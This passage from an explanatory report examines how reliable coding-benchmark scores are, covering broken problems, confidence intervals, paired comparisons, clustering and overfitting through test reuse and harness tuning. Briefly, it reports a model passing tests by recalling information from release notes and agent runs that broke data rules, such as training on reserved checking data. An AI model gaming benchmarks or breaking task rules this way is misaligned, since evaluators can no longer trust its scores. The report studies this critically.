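| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% |

Kimi K3 fell from first place to tenth. Most of these scores come from a single run, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5.6 Sol went from two points behind Kimi K3 to nine ahead, which is a substantial change. Scores may have risen overall partly because the corrected descriptions made the problems easier by giving models information they previously had to guess.

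A model's score can exceed the percentage of problems in a benchmark that are sound. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro are broken, yet the best model passed 80.3%. Some of the broken problems have tests that are too weak, which makes them easier to pass. On others, a model might guess a requirement that the problem doesn't state.

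A model might also pass a test because it remembers what the test requires. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in about 82. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, but Kadam reports a later top score of 97%, which requires solving at least 67 of them. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the release notes of the software it was repairing.

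## How precise a score from a few hundred problems is

Even with perfect unit tests, a model's score would depend on which problems the writers and which programs the model happened to write. Few benchmark papers estimate how much the score could vary for these reasons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites Bean and colleagues' finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

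### Miller's imagined population

The usual starting point is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller asks the reader to suppose that someone drew a benchmark's questions at random from a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population". The benchmark score is then an estimate of the model's average over that whole population. If the model gets one try at each of *n* problems and solves a share *p* of them, the standard error of the score is

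√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that solves about 85% of HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 164) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 5.5 points, so it runs from 79.5% to 90.5%. If someone repeatedly drew 164 new problems and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population average.

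Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems. A benchmark would need 1,275 problems to measure a score of 85% with a standard error of 1 point. Writing them would take about 6,400 hours at the five hours per task that ClassEval took.

### What more tries can reduce

Researchers can also run the model several times on each problem, which is much cheaper than writing new ones. Miller shows how much this helps by splitting the variance (the square of the typical error) of a single result into two parts:

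total variance = Var(*x*) + E[σ²]

*x* is the model's true success rate on a problem, so Var(*x*) measures how much that rate varies across problems. E[σ²] is the average variance of one try at a fixed problem, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers. Averaging *K* tries per problem divides E[σ²] by *K* but does not change Var(*x*).

Here are three invented models that would all average 85% on the population. The table gives the standard error of their scores on 164 problems, in percentage points:

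| Model | 1 try per problem | 10 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 85% of problems, never solves the rest | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Always solves 70% of problems, solves the rest half the time | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Solves every problem 85% of the time | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

With one try per problem, nobody could tell these models apart. More tries don't reduce the error in the first model's score, because it would repeat the same successes and failures. For the third model, every problem is equally hard, so more tries can remove all the error. Real models fall somewhere between the first and the third.

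A common mistake is to count every try as a separate problem. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, or 32,800 in all. For the first model in the table, putting *n* = 32,800 into the formula would give a standard error of 0.2 points, but the correct figure is still 2.8.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of being correct on each question becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness of the answers but triples Var(*x*) from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller recommends changing the temperature only to study the model at that temperature.

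### Scores close to 100%

The 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that small benchmarks have too few problems for this approximation. They tested this on simulated results, for which the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results for each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems). They then counted how often various kinds of interval contained the true rate.

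With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the observed results, were also too narrow. For a model that answers all 100 questions correctly, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never fail.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every true success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. It calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the score, so it doesn't collapse at 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then updates on the results. For HumanEval, the standard and Wilson intervals are:

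| Problems solved | Score | Standard 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 50.0% | 42.3% to 57.7% | 42.4% to 57.6% |
| 139 | 84.8% | 79.3% to 90.3% | 78.5% to 89.5% |
| 159 | 97.0% | 94.3% to 99.6% | 93.1% to 98.7% |
| 162 | 98.8% | 97.1% to 100.5% | 95.7% to 99.7% |
| 164 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 97.7% to 100% |

The Bayesian interval for a perfect score starts at 97.8%, almost the same place as Wilson's.

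For a score of 85% on 164 problems, the choice of interval hardly matters. The standard interval contains a true rate of 85% about 95% of the time, as intended. It contains a true rate of 97%, which is about where the leading models now are on HumanEval, only 87% of the time. A model with that rate will solve 162 or more problems in about 13% of draws, and the interval then lies entirely above 97%. Wilson's interval contains the same rate 97% of the time. The objection matters most for saturated benchmarks and very small ones. Wilson's interval can be computed in one line of code.

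### Two models on the same problems

Most people look at benchmark scores to compare models. The obvious method is to combine the two models' standard errors, but this wastes information if both attempted the same problems. Suppose models A and B each get one try at HumanEval:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 133 problems | 12 problems |
| A fails | 6 problems | 13 problems |

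Model A scores 88.4% and model B scores 84.8%, a gap of 3.7 points. If they had attempted different sets of problems, the standard error of the gap would be 3.8 points, partly because one set might be easier than the other. But they attempted the same problems, so neither had an easier set. A paired comparison uses the difference between their results on each problem, and its standard error is 2.6 points.

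The gap is still not convincing. The models agree on 146 problems, which don't favour either model, and disagree on 18. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would happen about 24% of the time (p = 0.24). This calculation is called the sign test or the exact McNemar test.

The same 3.7-point gap can be much stronger or weaker evidence:

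| Problems only A solves | Problems only B solves | p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.24 |
| 36 | 30 | about 0.54 |

When two models each get one try per problem, a gap of five problems or fewer cannot reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Even if one model solves five problems that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails, p = 0.06. On HumanEval, this means that no gap of 3 points or less can be statistically significant.

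A high p-value doesn't show that the models are equal, either. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.4 to +8.7 points, so A could be much better. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems, includes the same warning about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the difference between their results on one task had a p-value of 0.45.

*CIDR* (2026) compares a model's HumanEval results before and after further training on industrial source code. The original model solved 21 problems that the retrained one didn't, and the retrained one solved 10 that the original didn't. The gap of 11 problems, or 6.7 percentage points, gives p = 0.071, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

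### How much noise real models show

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied paired comparisons to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. Wang calls the two parts of Miller's variance data noise (from the choice of problems) and prediction noise (from the randomness of the answers). For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, the approximate figures are:

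| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one try | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many tries averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one try | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many tries averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Similar models tend to fail on the same problems, so pairing their results on each problem removes most of the error from the choice of problems. Much of the remaining error is prediction noise, the random variation in a model's answers to the same problem, which averaging over more tries reduces. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger part of the error in paired comparisons.

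Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, with one try per problem the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For models near 85% on HumanEval, that is 2.8 points, so a gap needs to be about 5.5 points, or nine problems, to be statistically significant.

Wang cautions that a statistically significant difference in average scores may be too small to matter. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 problems and model B has a 61% chance. With enough tries, the difference becomes statistically significant, even though it amounts to only one extra success in every hundred tries.

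### Choosing the number of problems

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) could choose the size of *CRUXEval* by experiment, because the language model Code Llama 34B generated its short Python functions and producing more took little effort. A model taking the test must predict what a function returns for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output.

After filtering, they drew repeated random samples of different sizes from about 1,700 of these problems and checked how often the weaker of two models scored higher. With 800 problems, Code Llama 34B reliably beat Code Llama 13B, so they chose that size.

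At that size, Gu and colleagues found about 1.5 points of noise from the choice of problems and only 0.2 from the randomness of the answers. They were measuring single models, where differences in difficulty don't cancel out, so this doesn't contradict Wang's result. They also used a low temperature, 0.2, for their pass@1 scores. Wang later found that most of the noise on CRUXEval comes from the choice of problems at 0.2 but from the randomness of the answers at 0.8, while the total stays about the same.

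*Eval-Arena*, an earlier project by Wang, Gu and others, compared thousands of pairs of models and recorded which gaps were significant:

| Benchmark | Problems | Smallest significant gap | Largest gap that was not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 points | 9.8 points |
| MBPP | 378 | 3.7 points | 5.8 points |
| CRUXEval, predicting outputs | 800 | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |

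Some gaps of almost 10 points (16 problems) between models on HumanEval could have been due to chance. The documentation for *Eval Arena*, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, reports that a benchmark's size mattered more than its quality. On MBPP+, the larger model scored higher in every series of models, which was not true on HumanEval+, even though MBPP's problems have more visible faults.

Benchmark makers can also work out in advance how many problems they need. Miller's example assumes that the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, that each model's rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there is no randomness in the answers. Detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time then takes about 727 problems. (Miller gives 969, which corresponds to a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models, but under these assumptions the variance is 1/12.) With 164 problems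 and the same assumptions, the smallest difference that can be detected 80% of the time is 6.3 points, or 14.1 points if each model gets one random try per problem.

Those assumptions are probably pessimistic for HumanEval, because strong models solve most of its problems nearly every time. Even so, 164 problems are probably too few to reliably detect a 3-point improvement.

When many models are ranked, some gaps will look significant by chance. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and about two would have p < 0.05. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this in a 2024 table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant, even though MMLU has 85 times as many questions as HumanEval. A paired test might have separated more of the models, but Chandrahas had only the overall scores.

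### Scores for single categories

Benchmark makers often divide a small set into categories. A model that solves 16 of 20 problems in a category scores 80%, with a standard error of 8.9 points. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the model could be mediocre or excellent in that category.

The highest and lowest category scores are even less reliable, because readers pick them out after seeing the results. Suppose a benchmark has 24 categories, as CodeEval does, with 20 problems in each, and a model has the same 80% chance of solving every problem. On average, its best category will score about 95% and its worst about 61%, so a report could easily describe strengths and weaknesses that the model doesn't have.

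Category scores are still useful for deciding what to look at next. If a model does badly on concurrency, somebody can write another 100 concurrency problems and see whether the weakness persists.

### Translated problems and other clusters

All these formulas assume that each problem is an independent draw, and translations of the same problem are not.

Miller's remedy is to treat each group of related problems as a cluster and to add the correlations within clusters to the variance. If every cluster has *m* problems, and the results of any two problems in a cluster have a correlation of *r*, the variance is multiplied by

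1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Miller applied the correction to MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. On results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, a factor of 1.88. That implies an *r* of about 0.28.

MultiPL-E's 161 problems in 19 languages make 3,059 entries. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error depends heavily on the correlation between translations:

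| Correlation | Standard error | Independent problems that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 points | 3,059 |
| 0.28, as in MGSM | 2.2 points | about 500 |
| 1 | 3.9 points | 161 |

The correlation could be higher for code than for school mathematics, because the method for solving a problem is the same in every programming language. It could also be lower, because models are much better at some languages than others.

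In *CIDR*, for example, the retrained model also did worse than the original on the PHP, JavaScript and TypeScript versions of HumanEval, by 9, 7 and 13 points. These versions reuse nearly the same problems as the Python one, so the results are good evidence that the drop in Python isn't specific to its syntax, but much weaker evidence that it would appear on other problems.

Functions from the same software project also form clusters, and EvoCodeBench's 275 problems come from only 25 projects. With so few clusters, the correction for clustering becomes unreliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both the standard and the clustered intervals were too narrow for small sets of clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters worked at every size they tried.

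### When nobody drew the problems at random

Miller treats a benchmark's problems as a random sample, but the problems in HumanEval and most other hand-written benchmarks were not randomly chosen. The standard error measures variation from random sampling, so it leaves out any bias in what the writers chose to include.

This bias can be far larger than the interval. The invented model that scored 90% on standalone functions would score only about 53% on the mix in Li and colleagues' 500 projects. With 164 standalone problems, the interval around its 90% extends 4.6 points on either side. With 16,400 standalone problems, it would extend only half a point, but the score would still be 90% and the bias would be just as large.

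GPT-4 scored 53% on DevEval and 21% on EvoCodeBench. The gap is about twelve standard errors if every problem counts as an independent draw. Clustering would reduce that number, but the two sets clearly aren't random draws from one population.

The problems are probably not independent. People who write several problems in a row have habits that make their problems more alike than random ones, but they also try not to repeat themselves, which makes the problems less alike. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in HumanEval, and its files mostly don't record who wrote each problem, so nobody can correct for clustering by author.

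The interval also doesn't include variation from the choices made in running the test. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that rewording the prompt or changing the temperature can reverse a ranking. As the amount of data grows, standard intervals get narrower but this variation stays the same, so they contain the true value less often.

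Another option is to make a claim about only these 164 problems, rather than a larger population. The selection of problems then introduces no sampling error, because the benchmark contains all of them. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper about using language models to screen scientific literature, calls sampling error "meaningless" when researchers have results for the complete population, and advises them to state which population any interval refers to.

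Randomness in the model's answers still adds uncertainty to the score. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case without this randomness, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores exactly 50% on every run, so the correct confidence interval for its score on those problems has zero width.

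The right interval therefore depends on whether the score is meant to describe these problems or the imagined population they came from. The second model in the earlier table always solved 70% of problems and solved the rest half the time. With ten tries at each of 164 problems, its score has a standard error of 0.7 points as a measure of those problems and 1.9 points as a measure of the population. Treating all 1,640 tries as independent gives 0.9 points, which is wrong for both. Ye cites a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues of repeated runs on code benchmarks, in which intervals calculated this way were about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as they should be for new ones.

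Published error bars often don't make this distinction clear. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks written by experts, reports both kinds. Its main interval estimates how much a score would move on "a different but equally reasonable set of tasks". It also reports the variation between five runs on the same tasks, for comparison with Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which report that kind. An interval based on repeated runs can be very narrow and still show almost nothing about how the model would do on other tasks.

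A claim about only the benchmark's own problems is safe but rarely what people want. Wang accepts such a claim for a driving test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those answers, or for a famous open problem, where solving it is the achievement. New solutions to HumanEval's problems, such as adding 1 to every number in a list, aren't useful in themselves. People care about the score because they hope it indicates how a model will do on other problems.

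The best reason to use Miller's interval anyway is that it gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty. If the same engineers had written another 164 problems with the same instructions and habits, the score would have been somewhat different, and the standard error is a reasonable guess at how different. Moving to other writers or another kind of code adds further uncertainty. If a gap between two models could easily disappear on a second set from the same writers, it can't support a broader claim.

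This standard error isn't a strict minimum, because a set with a planned mix of problems can vary less than a random one. MHPP always has 30 problems for each of its seven challenges, so the mix can't change by chance. But this makes little difference in practice, reducing the standard error of GPT-4o's 51.1% score from 3.45 to 3.40 points if each problem counts as one try.

Another advantage of the sign test is that it tests only whether the disagreements between two models look like coin tosses, so it doesn't need an imagined population of problems. On CodeSOTA's list for HumanEval, the first- and fifth-ranked models are 2.5 points apart, or about four problems. Even if the first model solved every problem the fifth did, plus four more, p would be 0.125.

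## Test sets with no training or development part

A standard error applies to a model run with settings fixed in advance. In practice, someone has to choose the temperature, prompt wording and model version. HumanEval has no separate problems for making these choices, only the 164 that produce the final score.

### Settings chosen on the test

Chen and colleagues used HumanEval results to choose Codex's temperature. They ran a version with 679 million parameters at several temperatures and found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Variety helps with pass@100 because only one of the 100 programs has to work. They used these two temperatures for Codex models of every size. They also ran two other models, GPT-Neo at three temperatures and GPT-J at two, and reported the best result for each.

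Choosing the temperature this way probably changed the scores very little, because there were only a few temperatures to choose from and a model solves mostly the same problems at each. The procedure even favoured the competing models, which were each given the temperature that produced their best results, while the largest Codex model used one chosen for a smaller model. Choosing among dozens of prompts in the same way is riskier.

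### Examples borrowed from another benchmark

Language models often do better if the prompt starts with a few solved problems. Researchers normally take these from a benchmark's training part, so that they resemble the test problems without giving any away. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, had to borrow examples from MBPP for their HumanEval prompts. Their method asks a model to outline its solution with loops and branches before writing the code. These are the pass@1 scores:

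| Prompt | ChatGPT, HumanEval | ChatGPT, MBPP | Codex, HumanEval | Codex, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 49.7% | 37.1% | 40.2% | 27.1% |
| Three solved examples | 52.5% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 33.2% |
| Examples with reasoning in plain English | 53.3% | 41.8% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| Examples with structured outlines | 60.6% | 47.0% | 49.8% | 38.3% |

Three solved examples from MBPP raised Codex's score by 6.1 points on MBPP but by only 2.7 points on HumanEval. Examples may help less on a benchmark they didn't come from. But ChatGPT gained about the same on both, so the evidence is mixed.

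Using structured outlines, ChatGPT scored 60.3% and 59.4% on HumanEval with two other sets of examples. The main results use the highest-scoring of the three sets, which would happen a third of the time if the set were chosen at random. Structured outlines beat plain-English reasoning by at least 7 points with all three sets, so the choice of set doesn't explain their lead.

### Low scores and poor prompts

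ChatGPT's HumanEval score rose from 49.7% to 60.6% when the prompt changed. A researcher who has only a test set, and refuses to tune prompts on it, might report the lower figure. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the prompt doesn't suit it. Comparisons also favour models whose developers put more work into their prompts.

Temperature may explain part of the 11-point difference. Li and colleagues ran the other prompts at 0.8, which had worked best for the small Codex model when it had 100 tries at a problem, but not when it had only one. For their own method, they generated the outlines at 0.8 and the final programs at 0. With a development set, they could have found the best temperature for each method before comparing them.

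Newer models' scores also depend on their setup. A coding agent runs inside a harness, a program that controls what input the model gets, which tools it can use and when it stops. *Meta-Harness* (2026) lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which range from 58.0% to 81.8% depending on the harness.

### No matched training problems

When a benchmark has training and test parts from the same source, as APPS does, researchers can measure how well learning carries over to new problems by training a model on the first part and comparing its success on problems it has and hasn't seen.

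Chen and colleagues did set aside some of their GitHub data, but only to measure how well Codex predicted unseen code. They had no equivalent set for problem solving. Codex-S scored about 9 points higher than Codex on HumanEval after extra training, but that training may have improved its programming or only made it more familiar with this kind of exercise. Matched training problems would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

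### The best of *m* versions

Suppose a researcher tries *m* versions of a prompt on HumanEval and reports the highest score. All the versions are equally good, and each score has a standard error *s* of 2.8 points. The highest of *m* scores will usually be above the true success rate, because the researcher picked it for being high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's expected excess is

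*c* × *s*

where *c* is the average maximum of *m* draws from a standard bell curve. For 20 versions, *c* is 1.87, so the expected excess is about 5.2 points.

The errors won't really be independent, because all the versions attempt the same problems. Each error has a part that all the versions share, for example because these 164 problems happen to be easy, and a part of its own. The shared part can't affect which version wins, and on average it is zero. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of *r*, the separate part has a standard deviation of *s*√(1 − *r*), and the expected excess becomes

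*c* × *s* × √(1 − *r*)

With a correlation of 0.64, the square root is 0.6:

| Versions tried | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 7.0 points | 4.2 points |

A correlation of 0.64 is plausible. Wang's rule of thumb is that the difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Versions of one model should be more alike than two different models, so their correlation should be higher.

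A researcher who compares the best of 20 versions with a single run of the baseline would see an average improvement of about 3 points, or five problems, even if no version was better than the baseline.

Usually some versions really are better. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 20 would score about 3.7 points above the average version, of which 1.0 would be real and 2.7 luck. Choosing on the test still tends to find a slightly better version, but its score overstates the improvement. A second set of problems, not used in the choice, would give an unbiased score for the winner.

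Published results show signs of this. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran several published agents five times each and found that many of the reported scores were higher than all five rerun scores. A typical single run would score higher than all five reruns only one time in six. Researchers may have reported their best run, although Kapoor and colleagues also found faulty scoring code and missing problems, which could have raised some scores.

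### When each version depends on the last score

The calculation assumes that the researcher wrote all 20 versions before seeing any scores. More often, people look at a score, change the prompt and try again, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. This is harder to correct for because each new version depends on earlier test scores.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to demonstrate the danger of reusing a test set. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, and put half in a training set and half in a test set. They kept the numbers that seemed to predict the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set, although nothing can predict a coin toss more than 50% of the time.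 The test set was about 60 times as large as HumanEval, but they also reused it far more, by checking 10,000 numbers against it, than a person trying prompts would.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, keeps most test results hidden. If the training and test scores are close, the researcher learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the researcher gets the test score with random noise added. This comparison normally uses a training set, so a test-only benchmark would need some other estimate of the score.

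*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method for competition leaderboards that doesn't need a training set. The leaderboard publishes a team's new score only if it clearly beats that team's previous best, and otherwise shows the previous best again. In one version, the improvement has to exceed one paired standard error. Suppose a new prompt on HumanEval solves 8 problems that the old one failed, but fails 6 that the old one solved. It leads by 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.3, so the leaderboard wouldn't publish its score. With 12 new successes and 6 new failures, the lead is 3.7 points and the standard error is 2.6, so the leaderboard would publish it.

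Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that shows why small tests are more vulnerable. Someone submits random answers to a yes/no test, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. After 100 submissions, the combined answers would score about 67% on a test of 164 questions but only about 54% on one of 4,000. The attack wouldn't work directly on code, since random text is almost never a working program.

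Neither method offers HumanEval much protection. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with (log *m* / *n*)^(1/3), for *m* submissions and *n* problems. Ignoring constants, that is about 26 percentage points for 20 submissions to a test of 164 problems. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of problems needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. Research groups that share what worked on HumanEval are similar to one participant with many accounts. HumanEval is also a public file, so nobody can withhold scores from the people who run it. The Ladder could be applied to MHPP, whose maintainers keep the problems private and score submissions themselves.

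### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Studies of large, heavily reused test sets have found less damage than the theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, which researchers had been tuning their models on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures closely, down to the instructions for the people who labelled the images. All the models did worse on the new images:

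| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If repeated tuning had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the scores nearly matched those on the original ImageNet test.

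The models' unchanged ranking is stronger evidence than the better models' smaller drops in accuracy. A model near 100% accuracy makes few errors, so its score usually falls by fewer points on a harder test. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's error rate nearly doubled.

Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a more direct check. Participants see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, and Kaggle uses a separate part only once, to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Blum and Hardt examined one photo-rating competition, with 200 teams and 1,830 submissions, and found that the best entries did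 about equally well on both parts. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats their best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

### Why 164 problems may fare worse

The new ImageNet test has 10,000 images. If a model scores 83% and the correlation is again 0.64, the best of 20 equally good versions would gain only about 0.4 points by luck, compared with about 3 points on HumanEval. Reusing the test set could therefore be harmless on ImageNet and still account for many of the improvements reported on a small code benchmark.

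The models that Recht and colleagues tested also scored anywhere from 21% to 83% on ImageNet, so moderate errors could hardly change the order of most of them. The order did change among models with close scores. The models ranked first and fourth on the original test, only 0.4 points apart, ranked third and first on the new one. The leading models on HumanEval have similarly close scores.

Kaggle participants also don't see the answers to the test, whereas anyone can read HumanEval's tests and reference solutions, see why a program failed, and add a sentence to the prompt to fix the failure. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a much more serious problem for agents than test data in a model's training, because a developer can build knowledge of the test directly into an agent, in the extreme case by letting it look up the answers.

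### What an agent benchmark should hold back

Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 benchmarks for agents and sorted them by how general an agent each was meant to test. They argue that the more general the claim, the more the held-back problems should differ from the ones developers can see:

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Example | What its makers should hold back | Benchmarks that do |
|---|---|---|---|
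| One fixed kind of problem | American school mathematics | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Booking flights on a site whose layout changes | Problems from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain | Web browsing | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in many domains | Web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues passed only five of the 17 benchmarks, though they also gave credit for plans to hold problems back. Seven had no held-back problems and no stated plans for any. The sorting is partly guesswork, because many papers didn't make clear how general their benchmark was supposed to be.

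One of their cases is STeP, the top agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, over 10 points more than the next agent, partly because its developers had written fixed procedures for WebArena's tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP adds "/user/" and the name to the web address. This would stop working if the site changed the format of its addresses, and it doesn't help on sites STeP's developers have never seen.

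Researchers could test a claim about short Python exercises with more short Python exercises. To test a claim about programming in general, they would need whole kinds of task that the model's developers hadn't seen, such as fixing bugs or working in another language.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) show in *Identical Runs, Different Results* how much the choice of held-back data can matter. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They could check their progress on flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the finished programs on a million other flights from 2006. The programs did improve on those flights, but only a third of the gain remained on flights from 2007.

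Picking the highest score can also select a run that broke the task's rules about data. In the same experiment, ten of 312 runs did so, for instance by training on flights reserved for checking progress, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting such runs before choosing the best.

### Automatic tuning on the test in 2026

In 2026, several research groups had language models improve harnesses by running them on benchmark tasks, studying the failures and rewriting the code. *Meta-Harness* used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for the search and the final score. It describes this as "standard practice" and says the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. Its developers checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks, but that check can't detect whether a harness came out ahead by chance. The final harness scored 76.4%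 with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for one of the harnesses the search started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks.

*Meta-Harness* did hold back test questions in another experiment, on text classification. The best candidate scored 56.7% on the questions used for the search, but the harness its developers selected scored 48.6% on the test questions. Some of this difference may be because the test questions were harder.

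A spread in scores between candidates doesn't mean that any of them is an improvement. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), ten new harnesses for one model scored between 64.0% and 70.8% on Terminal-Bench, and the original harness also scored 70.8%. The scores of ten equally good harnesses would typically span about 9 points on 89 tasks, with errors correlated at 0.64.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested one of these search methods with and without held-out tasks. When they used all 89 tasks for both the search and the final test, the average score across three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When they used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose a winner and 34 for the final test, the average stayed at 63.2%.

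They conclude that the search fits the tasks it was run on and doesn't generalize. They may well be right, but their experiment is too small to show it. The final test had 204 runs (34 tasks, each run twice with three models), so a gain of 2 percentage points would be about four extra successes. The search also had only half as many tasks to learn from.

Their comparison with a much simpler method is clearer. Running the original harness five times on each task, and using the tests to pick a successful attempt, raised the average to 82.0%. Kapoor and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that complex agents that planned and criticised their own work did no better on HumanEval than a model that tried again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the examples in the problem's description. One of the complex agents cost over 50 times as much to run.

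In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one benchmark for the search and another for the test. They ran the *Meta-Harness* method on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where it improved the agent's score. On the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, the new harness scored 69.0%, down from 73.2% for the original. Their own method raised the original score to 76.4%. Both changes are less than 1.5 standard errors, even if the three runs per task are treated as independent, so these results don't yet establish that one method transfers and the other doesn't.

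### The case for test-only sets

Despite these problems, one good reason to release a benchmark without a training part is that it discourages developers from training for the test. A model trained on 374 MBPP problems can learn MBPP's conventions, such as its one-sentence descriptions, and score higher without getting better at programming. But leaving out the training part only partly prevents this, because developers can write or collect similar problems themselves, as OpenAI did for Codex-S.

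Test-only sets also suit the way people use these models, since someone who asks a coding assistant for a function doesn't normally supply solved examples first. A test without examples measures what that person will get, although a company that can work on its prompts for weeks might care more about the best achievable score.

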